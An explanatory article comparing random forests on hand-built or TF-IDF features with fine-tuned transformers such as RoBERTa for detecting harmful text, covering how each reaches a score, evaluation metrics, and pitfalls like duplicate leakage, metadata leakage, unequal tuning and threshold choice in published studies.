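# Simple interpretable classifiers and fine-tuned transformers for detecting harmful text: accuracy, compute and explainability

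## The two kinds of classifier and what they are asked to do

A harmful-text classifier is a program that scores how likely a message is to break a stated safety policy and flags the message when the score passes a threshold. Social networks run these programs on posts, news sites run them on readers' comments, and chatbot companies run them on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. What counts as harmful depends on the policy, and may include hate speech, harassment, threats, or attempts to get a chatbot to misbehave.

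There are two common ways to build a classifier for harmful text. One is to write rules that turn each message into a short list of numbers, such as how many insults it contains, and train a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to find the combinations of numbers that go with harm. The other is to start from a pretrained transformer language model such as RoBERTa (2019) and adjust its weights on labelled messages. The random forest has a reputation for needing little compute and being easy to understand, and the transformer for being accurate. Both reputations need checking case by case, partly because people call quite different programs "simple".

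### From a policy to a flag

Moderation starts from a written policy, which is usually long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words for the social network Bluesky, 9,400 for X, 10,600 for TikTok and 26,300 for Meta. Neither a random forest nor a fine-tuned RoBERTa takes any of that text as input. People apply the policy to a sample of messages, and the classifier learns from their labels, including the wrong ones. Two of the researchers independently labelled a test set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, and a third settled the disagreements. The first two labellers' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

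A trained classifier gives each message a score, typically between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a message is flagged. A low threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more innocent ones. Missed hate remains visible to the people it targets, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links such exposure to worse mental health and to violence offline. A wrong flag hides legitimate speech or, where a person checks every flag, takes up a reviewer's time.

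Harmful messages are also rare, so a classifier has far more chances to flag a harmless message than to miss a harmful one. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 annotated tweets representative of one day in September 2022. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe, under a policy that also covers pornography and self-harm.

Harmful text is hard to detect because individual words don't always indicate whether a message is harmful. "I could kill for a coffee" is harmless, though it contains a violent word. "Nobody wants you here, go back where you came from" is hostile, and most hate or harassment policies would probably cover it, but none of its words would appear on a list of insults or threats.

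### How a random forest reaches a score

A random forest takes numbers as input, so someone has to choose which features of the text to measure. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, a 2025 review of the field, lists the usual choices as word sequences, word lists, sentiment scores, and LIWC, a tool that counts words in psychological categories. An example with five hand-built features is enough to show how the method works.

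| Feature | "I could kill for a coffee" | "Nobody wants you here, go back where you came from" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 6 | 10 |
| Words on a list of violent verbs | 1 | 0 |
| Words on a list of insults | 0 | 0 |
| Second-person words ("you", "your") | 0 | 2 |
| Share of letters that are capitals | 0.05 | 0.025 |

From this point on the forest has only these numbers to work with. The coffee is gone, and so is "go back".

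A decision tree divides the training messages by one feature at a time. At each node the training program tries pairs of a feature and a cut-off, and keeps the pair that leaves the purest groups. The usual measure of purity, which scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* (part of the manual of a widely used Python library) sets out, is the Gini impurity: for each class take its share p of the group, compute p(1 − p), and add up the results. With two classes, a group of one kind only has impurity 0 and an even mixture has 0.5. Suppose there are ten training messages, four of them harmful:

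| Training messages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Violent verb and "you" | 3 | 0 |
| Violent verb, no "you" | 0 | 1 |
| "You", no violent verb | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 3 |

Before any split, the impurity is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Splitting on the violent verb gives a group of four messages, three of them harmful (impurity 0.375), and a group of six, one of them harmful (0.278). The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.317. Splitting on "you" gives two groups of five, with impurities of 0.48 and 0.32 and a weighted average of 0.40. The tree therefore splits on the violent verb, which gives the lower weighted impurity.

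If the tree stopped there, a message's score would be the share of harmful messages in its group. The coffee message would score 3/4, or 0.75, and the "go back" message 1/6, or 0.17, so both would be misclassified at a threshold of 0.5. A further split on "you" corrects the coffee message, because it separates the three threats with a violent verb from the one harmless remark with a violent verb, and the coffee message falls on the harmless side. The same split groups the "go back" message with two harmless messages that also address someone. More depth will not reliably help, because none of the five numbers measures anything hostile about that message. Someone would have to add a feature, such as a list of phrases that tell people to leave the country, which would catch this wording but miss others.

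A single deep tree fits its training messages closely and can look quite different when a few of them change. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, addressed this by growing many trees and adding randomness in two places. First, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample. The program draws messages at random from the training set and puts each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and about a third not at all. The left-out messages provide an error estimate without a separate test set, since each message can be scored using only the trees that never trained on it. Second, at every node, the program considers only a few randomly chosen features. The scikit-learn documentation recommends the square root of the total number for classification, or five per node for 25 features.

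Breiman also explained why this should work by proving that the forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the trees (how far, on average, the votes for the right class exceed those for the wrong one) and ρ is the average correlation between them. He thought the bound was likely to be loose, but it shows the trade-off between strength and correlation. Halving the correlation while keeping the strength fixed halves the bound. Withholding features makes each tree a bit worse but also makes the trees err on different cases, and in his experiments the gain outweighed the loss. On a letter-recognition data set, the individual trees got 19.8% of cases wrong and the forest got 3.5% wrong.

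Breiman combined the trees by giving each one vote, while scikit-learn averages their probabilities. The two methods give similar results for trees grown to full depth, because most final groups contain only one class and so a tree usually returns 0 or 1. If 31 of 100 trees put the coffee message in a harmful group, it scores 0.31, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 does not flag it. Gradient-boosted trees, the method behind LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, take the same numbers as input, but they are shallow and trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

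### How a fine-tuned transformer reaches a score

RoBERTa takes the message itself as input. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (common words whole, rarer ones in pieces) and adds a special classification marker at the front. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In every layer, the model uses attention to recompute each token's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the message, with larger weights for those that training has made relevant to that token. After a few layers, the vector for "kill" in the coffee message includes information from "for a coffee", so it differs from the vector for "kill" in "I will kill you".

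The model acquires most of this sensitivity to context before it is trained on any moderation labels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train models of this family by hiding some of the words in a large body of general text and having the model predict each one from the words on both sides. A model that can fill the gap in "I could ___ for a coffee" has probably already learned the idiom.

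Developers turn such a model into a classifier by adding a classification head, a small layer that converts the final vector of the classification marker into one number per class. The softmax function then converts these numbers into probabilities. If the head returns 2.0 for harmless and −1.0 for harmful, the softmax gives 0.95 and 0.05. Fine-tuning runs labelled messages through the model and compares the probabilities with the labels. It then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error and adjusts the weights accordingly, in both the pretrained layers and the head.

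Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a collection from about 50 news sites. They went through the comments once, 32 at a time, adjusting the model's weights 625 times. Each adjustment was very small (a learning rate of 0.00002), so the weights stayed close to their pretrained values.

So the transformer receives the information that the five features discard, though it may not use it. Dhara and Sheth describe the toxic comments that their model missed as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, and "go back where you came from" fits that description. The comments it wrongly flagged tended to be political or emotional, with strong words but no harassment. A forest makes the same two kinds of mistake on the test messages, though a fine-tuned model should make them less often.

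### Three inputs that pass for simple

Comparisons in this field often set "traditional" models against transformers and call the traditional ones simple or interpretable. That label tends to refer to the final classifier, such as a random forest or a regression. The input to that classifier matters at least as much, and it can be one of three quite different kinds.

When a classifier uses a few dozen hand-built features, each feature has a name and a person can recompute its value from the message. However, Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, object that such features take a long time to design, depend on expert knowledge of the domain, transfer poorly to new tasks, and keep the model from benefiting fully from large amounts of training data.

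TF-IDF weights need no such design work. The program gives every word in the training collection its own column and fills it with the number of times the word occurs in the message, multiplied by a factor that is high for rare words. In the version that scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* gives as the default, the factor is ln((1 + n)/(1 + d)) + 1, for n messages of which d contain the word. Take 10,000 messages, with "kill" in 99 of them and "you" in 3,999. The factor is 5.6 for "kill" and 1.9 for "you", so one "kill" weighs about as much as three "you"s. (A final step rescales each message's weights to a common length.)

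With one column for each different word, 10,000 short documents need about 100,000 columns, by scikit-learn's estimate. Word order is lost, and a word that never occurred in training has no effect on the result. Columns for pairs of adjacent words preserve some of the order, so that "go back" gets its own weight. Columns for short runs of characters help with misspellings.

Each column still has a name, but 100,000 columns are too many for a person to read, and a forest that combines them is much harder to interpret than the five-row table above. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025) compared 38 models in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*. All the traditional models, including the random forest, took TF-IDF weights as input. They describe these models as more interpretable, but they measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1, not interpretability.

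A simple classifier can also be fitted to frozen neural embeddings, which are vectors taken from one layer of a pretrained network without adjusting the network. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) used this method when deciding how much of a 32-layer language model to keep for a moderation system. It fitted a logistic regression to the vectors from each layer. On 514 held-out user requests, layer 18 scored 0.770 on a measure of detection at low false-positive rates, against 0.696 for the full stack. The regression itself is simple and takes little compute to train, but its inputs are unnamed coordinates in a hidden layer, and computing them requires running 18 layers of a large language model.

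### Counting the errors

The test results of Dhara and Sheth's RoBERTa on 4,000 comments make a convenient example, because all four counts are available.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 196 | 120 |
| Not toxic | 118 | 3,566 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 196 of 314, or 62.4%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 196 of 316, or 62.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 62.2%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. In the test by Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on random posts. Its F1 was 0.22, well below the ordinary average of 0.56.

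Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94% in the table, but a program that never flags anything would score 92% on the same comments. F1 can also be misleadingly high, since some papers average it over both classes (macro F1). The harmless class here has an F1 of 0.97, so a paper could report the same model's F1 as 0.62 for the harmful class alone or 0.79 averaged over both.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags (118 of 3,684 in the table, or 3.2%). The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Dhara and Sheth report an AUC of 0.94.

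A classifier can have a high AUC but poor precision, because neither axis of the ROC curve depends on how common harm is. Suppose a classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate as in the table, but runs on 100,000 messages of which 0.29% are harmful, the rate that Tonneau and colleagues found for hate on Twitter. It catches 180 of the 290 harmful messages and wrongly flags about 3,200 others, so its precision drops from 62% to about 5%. Tonneau and colleagues saw this happen with real systems, where no threshold on any classifier they tried gave both high precision and high recall. Ranking tweets by score worked much better. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the scores are a good way to decide what human reviewers should look at first, but not what to remove automatically.

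### The alternatives in 2026

RoBERTa is seven years old, but encoders, the type of transformer to which it belongs, are still widely used. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls them "the workhorse of production NLP". On GLUE, a general test of language understanding, it lists scores of 84.7 for BERT-base, 86.4 for RoBERTa-base and 88.1 for DeBERTaV3-base. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts up to 8,192 tokens of input (*moBERTo*, 2026), though the longer input limit doesn't help with ten-word messages. Newer encoders are not always more accurate. In *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026), the ModernBERT models ran faster but scored lower than the DeBERTa models. Classifiers based on word weights are still a strong baseline on bluntly worded text. On posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront,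 *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports 89.7% accuracy for a TF-IDF model and 93.2% for gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion weights.

The bigger change is that a large language model can take the policy itself as input, so a new rule needs a new prompt instead of thousands of new labels. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how Google's ShieldGemma receives a written policy and a message, then scores the message by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the message breaks the policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a similar model with 3 billion parameters, and the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. General-purpose models also do well at this. The best one that Majumdar and colleagues prompted with Bluesky's policy reached an F1 of 0.60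 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for the deployed system and 0.14 for Llama Guard, a specialised safety model. These figures are rough because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts.

Developers also still train classifiers on labels. Iris Content Guard, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, takes no policy prompt and returns 14 scores, one per category of harm, in a single pass. It is in effect a fine-tuned classifier like RoBERTa, but with 28.7 billion parameters. Ovalle and colleagues found that it caught 78.6% of harmful requests when each model could flag at most 5% of safe ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted with Reflection's policy, had almost the same F1 (88.5% against 88.8%) but caught only 46.6% under that limit, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. The test set was Reflection's own, which probably favours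 its model. On public test sets, after the removal of items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, the best prompted reasoning model had a slightly higher F1 than Iris but used several times as much compute.

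## Setting up a fair test: data, features, tuning and thresholds

The setup of a comparison can affect the result more than the choice of model. In two studies from 2025 that seem to show simple classifiers close behind transformers, the gap depended on the input. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Engineering in the Transformer Era*, trained four models on 24,000 online comments, used another 8,000 for tuning (the validation set) and kept 8,000 more for the final test. With only the text as input, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, ranked toxic comments far better than the classical models did. When every model also received eight columns of data about each comment, such as its number of likes, LightGBM matched ALBERT. In the 38-model comparison by Abusaqer and colleagues, a random forest scored 4.3 F1 points below RoBERTa on raw text, but only 1.7 points below it on cleaned text.

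In neither study did the gap close because the simple model got much better at detecting harm from the text.

### Duplicates and mixed sources

Online messages are often duplicated because people repost them, spammers paste them by the hundred, and researchers reuse messages from existing collections. If a tester splits the messages into training and test sets without removing duplicates, copies of the same message end up in both, and a classifier can label the test copies correctly by memorising the training copies. This is a form of leakage, where a classifier has information during testing that it would not have in real use.

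Removing duplicates before the split can shrink a data set considerably. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) pooled nine collections of prompts to study jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules). Removing duplicates cut the total from 56,271 prompts to 43,523. Exact matching misses copies that differ only in a link or a username, so it helps to remove links and usernames before comparing texts, and to keep any remaining near-copies on the same side of the split.

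Duplicates favour some models over others. A forest of deep trees can memorise individual messages, while a logistic regression or a series of shallow boosted trees mostly can't. Abusaqer and colleagues' results on two large data sets may show the effect:

| Model | F1, cleaned set (160,500 messages) | F1, raw set (267,388 messages) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 77.5 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
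| Random forest | 81.5 | 88.5 | 7.1 |
| RoBERTa | 86.5 | 91.9 | 5.4 |
| Logistic regression | 81.8 | 83.7 | 1.9 |
| LightGBM | 78.9 | 79.2 | 0.3 |

Both sets come from a collection that merges 18 sources. Its creators removed duplicates from the cleaned version, but Abusaqer and colleagues don't mention removing any from the raw one. They suggest that scores are higher on the raw set because cleaning destroys useful information. That can't explain the random forest's gain, because it did slightly better on the cleaned text when they ran it on both versions of another set of 48,049 messages. Duplicates in the raw set would explain the pattern, since the models that memorise most easily gained the most. The raw set is also larger, which probably accounts for part of the gain, though LightGBM barely improved with the extra messages.

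Pooling sources creates another shortcut. The set of 48,049 messages combines three collections, of which 83%, 32% and 26% are hateful by the study's labels. A program that flagged every message from the first collection and none from the other two would reach an F1 of 78.5. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising vocabulary typical of one collection, which makes the forest's 88.3 on this set less impressive than it looks. Studies that pool sources should compute this baseline and report results for each source separately.

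### What the classifier can know when it decides

A classifier that screens comments before publication can use the text and perhaps some facts about the author and the thread, but no information about what happens later. The tester therefore needs to know when each feature's value becomes available and where it comes from. Ding and colleagues' results depend almost entirely on this.

| Model | AUC, text only | AUC, with metadata | Weighted F1, text only | Weighted F1, with metadata |
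|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.778 | 0.977 | 0.856 | 0.951 |
| Random forest | 0.755 | 0.976 | 0.851 | 0.954 |
| LightGBM | 0.785 | 0.980 | 0.818 | 0.956 |
| ALBERT | 0.935 | 0.979 | 0.848 | 0.939 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that, with good features, a model that needs little compute can perform as well as a transformer. Their eight feature columns are a "rating", counts of five reader reactions (likes, disagree, funny, wow and sad), a comment count, and the number of people who annotated the comment for toxicity.

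Ding and colleagues name the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge as the source of their 40,000 comments. That data set consists of comments from Wikipedia talk pages, according to *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020). But seven of the eight columns in the data Ding and colleagues used appear instead in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, which covers the Civil Comments collection, so the comments almost certainly come from there. Ding and colleagues count 14.3% of them as toxic, while *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives 8% for the whole collection, so either the sample was not random or the labels were not the usual ones.

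The number of toxicity annotators is the clearest problem. It exists only because Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid people to label the comments for research as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", as *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes. A new comment on a news site has no annotators, so no working moderation system could use this column. The number may also help a classifier predict the label for the wrong reason. Most comments had up to ten annotators but some had thousands, and Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*, found only a vague official reason, "sampling and strategies used to enforce rater accuracy". If Jigsaw sent suspicious or disputed comments to more people, a high count would be a sign of toxicity.

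The rating has two values, rejected and approved. On the Civil Comments platform, anyone submitting a comment first had to rate several other comments, and their own, for quality and civility. Civil's *Peer Reviews* explains that these ratings determined whether a comment appeared on the site, and MediaShift (2016) reported that the system had blocked about 2% of comments shortly after its launch. A related Hugging Face page also mentions that the original archive came with civility labels from commenters. The rating column most likely records the outcome of this process. If so, the models received one group's verdict on a comment's civility and had to predict another group's verdict on its toxicity. The two verdicts must overlap a great deal, so a site that already has the first has little need of a classifier, although they sometimes differ (the example on the dataset card is a friendly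 comment with a toxicity of 0 and the rating "rejected").

Reader reactions accumulate only after publication. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend ALBERT for new comments and the models that need less compute for cleaning up existing threads. The second use is reasonable if the test uses reactions collected at the same point after publication as they would be in practice. However, if the site blocked a comment before anyone saw it, the comment has no reactions, so the reaction columns repeat some of the information in the rating.

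Ding and colleagues added all eight metadata columns at once, so their results don't show how much the legitimate ones contributed. All four models ended up within about 0.004 of one another in AUC, regardless of how well they had done on text alone, which suggests that they relied mostly on the metadata. Adding the columns in groups would help, as would training one model on the metadata alone. The results also don't show whether hand-built features of the text itself are useful, because they computed several, including the share of capital letters, readability and sentiment, but give no separate results for them. Only the text-only columns of the table compare how well the two kinds of classifier perform on the message alone, and there ALBERT scores 0.18 higher than the forest.

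### Text in the form that suits each model

Cleaning helps a TF-IDF model by merging columns that mean the same thing, as when lowercasing puts "Kill" and "kill" in one column. RoBERTa was pretrained on ordinary prose, with its capitals, punctuation and common words, so cleaned text looks unlike its pretraining data. Abusaqer and colleagues removed links, usernames, special characters and common words, lowercased everything, and wrote out numbers and emojis as words. A typical list of common words would turn "Nobody wants you here, go back where you came from" into "nobody wants go back came". This does little harm to a TF-IDF model, which ignores word order anyway, but it deprives a transformer of much of the sentence.

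On the 48,049 messages, cleaning the text raised the forest's F1 from 88.3 to 89.1 and lowered RoBERTa's from 92.6 to 90.8. This narrowed the gap between them from 4.3 points to 1.7, with about two thirds of the change due to RoBERTa's lower score. The gap is 3.5 points when each model uses the text that suits it. CatBoost, the best traditional model on raw text, trails RoBERTa by 3.0 points.

A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the form of the text for each model on validation data, as with any other setting. Hand-built features also need care, because lowercasing the messages before measuring the share of capitals makes that share zero for every message.

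### Equal tuning budgets

Every model has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the learning rate. Researchers usually try several combinations and keep the one with the best validation score. Trying more combinations tends to raise that score, so tuning one model extensively while leaving the other at its default settings biases the comparison in favor of the first.

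Abusaqer and colleagues describe an automated search for settings for their transformers but not for their traditional models, although they refer to "carefully tuned traditional approaches". Ding and colleagues searched a grid of settings for the classical models and a random selection for ALBERT, but don't give the number of trials for either.

Jesse Dodge, together with Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each number of trials, n, instead of a single best score. It needs no extra training, only the scores from the random search that the researchers have already run. For each score v, take the share of trials that scored v or less, and raise it to the power n. That estimates the chance that n random trials all score v or less. Do the same for the share that scored strictly less than v, and subtract. The difference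 is the chance that the best of the n trials scores exactly v, so the expected best score is

E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

In an invented example, each model has five trials. The forest's validation F1 scores are 0.56, 0.57, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.59. The transformer's are 0.30 (from a learning rate that was far too high), 0.55, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64. For n = 1 the formula gives the plain average, which is 0.576 for the forest and 0.542 for the transformer. For n = 2 it gives 0.582 for the forest and 0.602 for the transformer. The forest is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, but the transformer is better for someone who can run two.

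Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimator is biased downward. In the example, this happens because the formula can count the same trial twice in a pair. Averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different trials gives 0.617 for the transformer instead of 0.602. The bias matters most when n is close to the number of trials run, and it lowers the estimate more for the model whose scores vary more, which here is the transformer.

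The effect also appears in real experiments. Card and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a logistic regression on word counts and a small neural network, both trained to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. The regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network for larger ones. In another experiment, they measured the budget in time and compared inputs to a classifier. Simple word vectors were best with less than two hours, and frozen vectors from a pretrained language model were best with between about six hours and a day. With ten days, fine-tuning the language model as well worked best.

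Comparing models after the same number of tuning trials can give a different result from comparing them after the same tuning time, because one fine-tuning run usually takes much longer than training one forest. Giving each model twenty trials favours the transformer, while giving each a day favours the forest. Plotting performance against both trials and time lets readers look up the result for their own budget.

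### Thresholds from validation data, for both models

The models' raw scores are not on a common scale, so a threshold of 0.5 can work well for one model and poorly for another. This probably explains why, in Ding and colleagues' text-only results, ALBERT had by far the best AUC but a lower weighted F1 than the logistic regression and the forest.

Weighted F1 averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size. With 14.3% toxic comments, a program that flagged nothing would score 0.79 and get 86% of its decisions right. ALBERT got only 83% right, evidently because it flagged too many harmless comments. Ding and colleagues had trained it with extra weight on toxic comments to make up for their rarity, which raises its toxicity scores, and they describe no search for a better threshold. Since ALBERT ranked the comments well, a higher threshold would probably have put it in first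 place. The researchers also chose each model's hyperparameters by weighted F1, which depends mostly on performance on harmless comments.

In a fair test, the tester uses the same rule to set every model's threshold, such as choosing the threshold with the highest F1 for harmful messages, or the lowest one that flags at most 3% of harmless messages. The tester finds each model's threshold on the validation messages and keeps it fixed for the test. Choosing it on the test set inflates the score, and choosing it carefully for only one model favours that model. Majhi and colleagues, for instance, describe a threshold search for LightGBM but not for the transformers they compared it with.

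The same rule applies to other decisions based on held-out scores, such as when to stop training. Abusaqer and colleagues stopped training their transformers after three rounds without improvement, but don't specify which messages they used to measure improvement. If they used the test messages, the transformers' scores are a little too high.

A fair comparison also depends on knowing which class the scores refer to. For a collection of 16,672 tweets, 32% of them hateful, Abusaqer and colleagues report that RoBERTa had a precision of 88.7%, a recall of 90.8% and an accuracy of 85.9%. If the precision and recall were for hateful tweets, the accuracy would be 93%. The three figures are consistent only if precision and recall are for the harmless tweets, so the F1 of 89.7 in the same table doesn't measure how well RoBERTa detects hate.

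### Several random seeds

Training is partly random. Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the classification head and goes through the messages in random order, and a random forest samples messages and features at random. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so changing it produces a somewhat different model even with the same settings and data.

A single training run can score well by luck. Training each model with at least five random seeds on the same split, and reporting the average and spread, shows how much of the difference between models' scores could be due to chance. Reporting only the best of five runs for one model gives it an unfair advantage, just as a larger tuning budget would.

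Abusaqer and colleagues report F1 scores on raw text of 92.62 for RoBERTa, 92.55 for BERT and 92.52 for DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the messages into five parts and tests on each part in turn, but they published only one figure per model and not the spread across the five tests. Differences of a tenth of a point could easily be noise. Ding and colleagues do give confidence intervals, computed by resampling 1,000 times. These intervals reflect chance in the selection of test comments but don't include random variation from training.

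### Why a ready-made model is not a fair opponent

Some comparisons include a moderation model that the researchers downloaded and used unchanged. It usually performs worse than a classifier they trained themselves, and the main reason may be that it learned a different definition of harm.

The 48,049-message set, for example, contains 27,761 "hateful" messages, but the original annotators had marked 19,190 of these as offensive language rather than hate speech, and another 1,742 are insults from a separate collection. A perfect hate-speech detector that flagged neither group would have a recall of 25% on this set. A random forest trained on part of the set learns the broader definition from thousands of labels, along with the peculiarities of each source. Majhi and colleagues' finding that none of the ready-made guard models they tried matched a model they had trained for the task has the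 same weakness.

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by fine-tuning the downloaded model on the same training messages or, if it accepts a written policy, giving it the definition the annotators followed. They can also test both models on a source neither has seen. At the very least, they should choose the downloaded model's threshold on the same validation data. Running the downloaded model unchanged can still help show whether a classifier is worth training, but it can't settle whether simple classifiers are as good as transformers.

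### What it takes to say that one model matches another

Ding and colleagues considered two models different if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and took overlap as a sign of parity. With metadata, the AUC intervals of LightGBM (0.978 to 0.982) and ALBERT (0.978 to 0.980) overlap. But a small or noisy test produces wide intervals, which overlap more easily, so under this rule a worse experiment is more likely to find parity. Their intervals also look too narrow. For an AUC of 0.78 on 8,000 comments with 14% toxic, a standard approximation gives an interval of about ±0.017, while theirs is ±0.007. On weighted F1, the intervals don't overlap, so by their own rule LightGBM beat ALBERT.

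To claim that a simple model "matches" a transformer, testers need to set a non-inferiority margin before the test. This margin is the largest shortfall they will accept. The simple model matches the transformer if the whole 95% confidence interval for its shortfall lies below the margin. The margin should be based on the intended use. For example, if 290 of every 100,000 messages are harmful, a margin of 5 percentage points of recall means accepting up to about 15 more missed harmful messages per 100,000.

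Abusaqer and colleagues say their traditional models have "significantly lower computational costs". They name their hardware, two Nvidia A100 GPUs, but don't report training time, running time or memory use for any model. The claim is plausible, but without these measurements readers can't judge whether the saving justifies losing 3 points of F1.

Both models score the same test messages, and a paired comparison takes advantage of that. Suppose the tester has chosen thresholds that give both models the same false-positive rate on the validation data, and now wants to compare recall on 1,000 harmful test messages. These counts are invented:

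| | Transformer catches it | Transformer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Forest catches it | 700 | 40 |
| Forest misses it | 65 | 195 |

The transformer's recall is 76.5% and the forest's is 74.0%. The McNemar test uses only the messages on which the models disagree. The transformer is right on 65 of these and the forest on 40. If the two models were equally good, each would be right on about half. The test statistic is (65 − 40)² / (65 + 40) = 5.95, which gives a p-value of about 0.015, so the transformer is very probably better.

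With b = 65, c = 40 and N = 1,000 messages, the standard error of the difference in recall is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, or 1.02 points. The 95% interval for the forest's shortfall is 2.5 ± 2.0 points, or 0.5 to 4.5. The whole interval is above zero and below the 5-point margin, so the forest is worse but non-inferior. Treating the two recalls as if they came from separate sets of messages would give an interval of 2.5 ± 3.8 points, which is too wide to support either conclusion.

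Suppose a smaller test has only 100 harmful messages, of which the transformer alone catches 9 and the forest alone catches 5. With so few disagreements, the exact binomial form of the McNemar test is better, and it gives a p-value of 0.42. The difference is not significant, but the interval for the forest's shortfall runs from −3 to 11 points, so the forest might be slightly better or much worse. The result therefore doesn't show that the models are equivalent. The same calculation on harmless messages would check whether the false-positive rates are still close on the test set. Ding and colleagues list the McNemar test among their keywords but report no result from one.

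## Accuracy when new messages resemble the training data

When test messages come from the same sources as the training messages, fine-tuned transformers usually make fewer mistakes than random forests. The gap varies widely between tasks. On jailbreak prompts it can be too small to measure, while on hate speech the better transformers make a third to a half fewer errors. In nearly all of these comparisons, the forest takes thousands of TF-IDF weights as input, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a forest would do with a short list of named features.

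### One experiment, four tasks

Majhi and colleagues made the broadest comparison. For their main task, detecting jailbreaks, they shuffled together the prompts from all nine of their collections, then set aside 5,924 for testing, a little over half of them jailbreaks. They checked that no test prompt was an exact copy of a training prompt. The test set probably still contains some near-copies of training prompts, because one of the collections comes from a program that generates jailbreaks automatically.

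Majhi and colleagues trained a forest of 300 trees on about 20,000 input columns. Almost all were TF-IDF weights for words, word pairs and short runs of characters. Eight were hand-built features: the length of the prompt, its number of words, their average length, a measure of repetition, and the shares of punctuation, capitals, digits and special characters. They trained LightGBM and a support vector machine (SVM, a linear classifier that gives each column a single weight) on the same columns. They also fine-tuned two transformers, DeBERTa-v3 (184 million weights) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), with LoRA, which saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them.

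| Model | Jailbreaks missed (of 3,168) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 2,756) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 186 | 66 | 0.960 |
| SVM | 134 | 95 | 0.964 |
| LightGBM | 131 | 68 | 0.968 |
| DeBERTa, LoRA | about 143 | about 90 | 0.963 |
| Gemma, LoRA | about 92 | about 69 | 0.974 |

Most of these counts are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by a few messages. The forest's accuracy is 95.8% and DeBERTa's is 96.1%, a difference of about 18 messages. By the McNemar test, that difference would be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 84 messages. Each model made 230 to 250 errors, so they would have to share about 200 of them, which is very unlikely. When Majhi and colleagues compared the errors of an SVM with those of Mamba-130M, a neural network with a different design from DeBERTa's, only 23% overlapped. The difference in accuracy is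 therefore not a good reason to prefer DeBERTa to the forest. The forest misses more jailbreaks and flags fewer harmless messages than DeBERTa, but slightly lowering its threshold might remove that difference too.

Gemma made about 90 fewer errors than the forest, a difference that would be statistically significant even if the two models had never failed on the same prompt. It also made about a fifth fewer errors than LightGBM, the best of the models trained on TF-IDF weights. But Gemma is more than ten times the size of DeBERTa, so its result doesn't show how well a transformer of RoBERTa's size can do.

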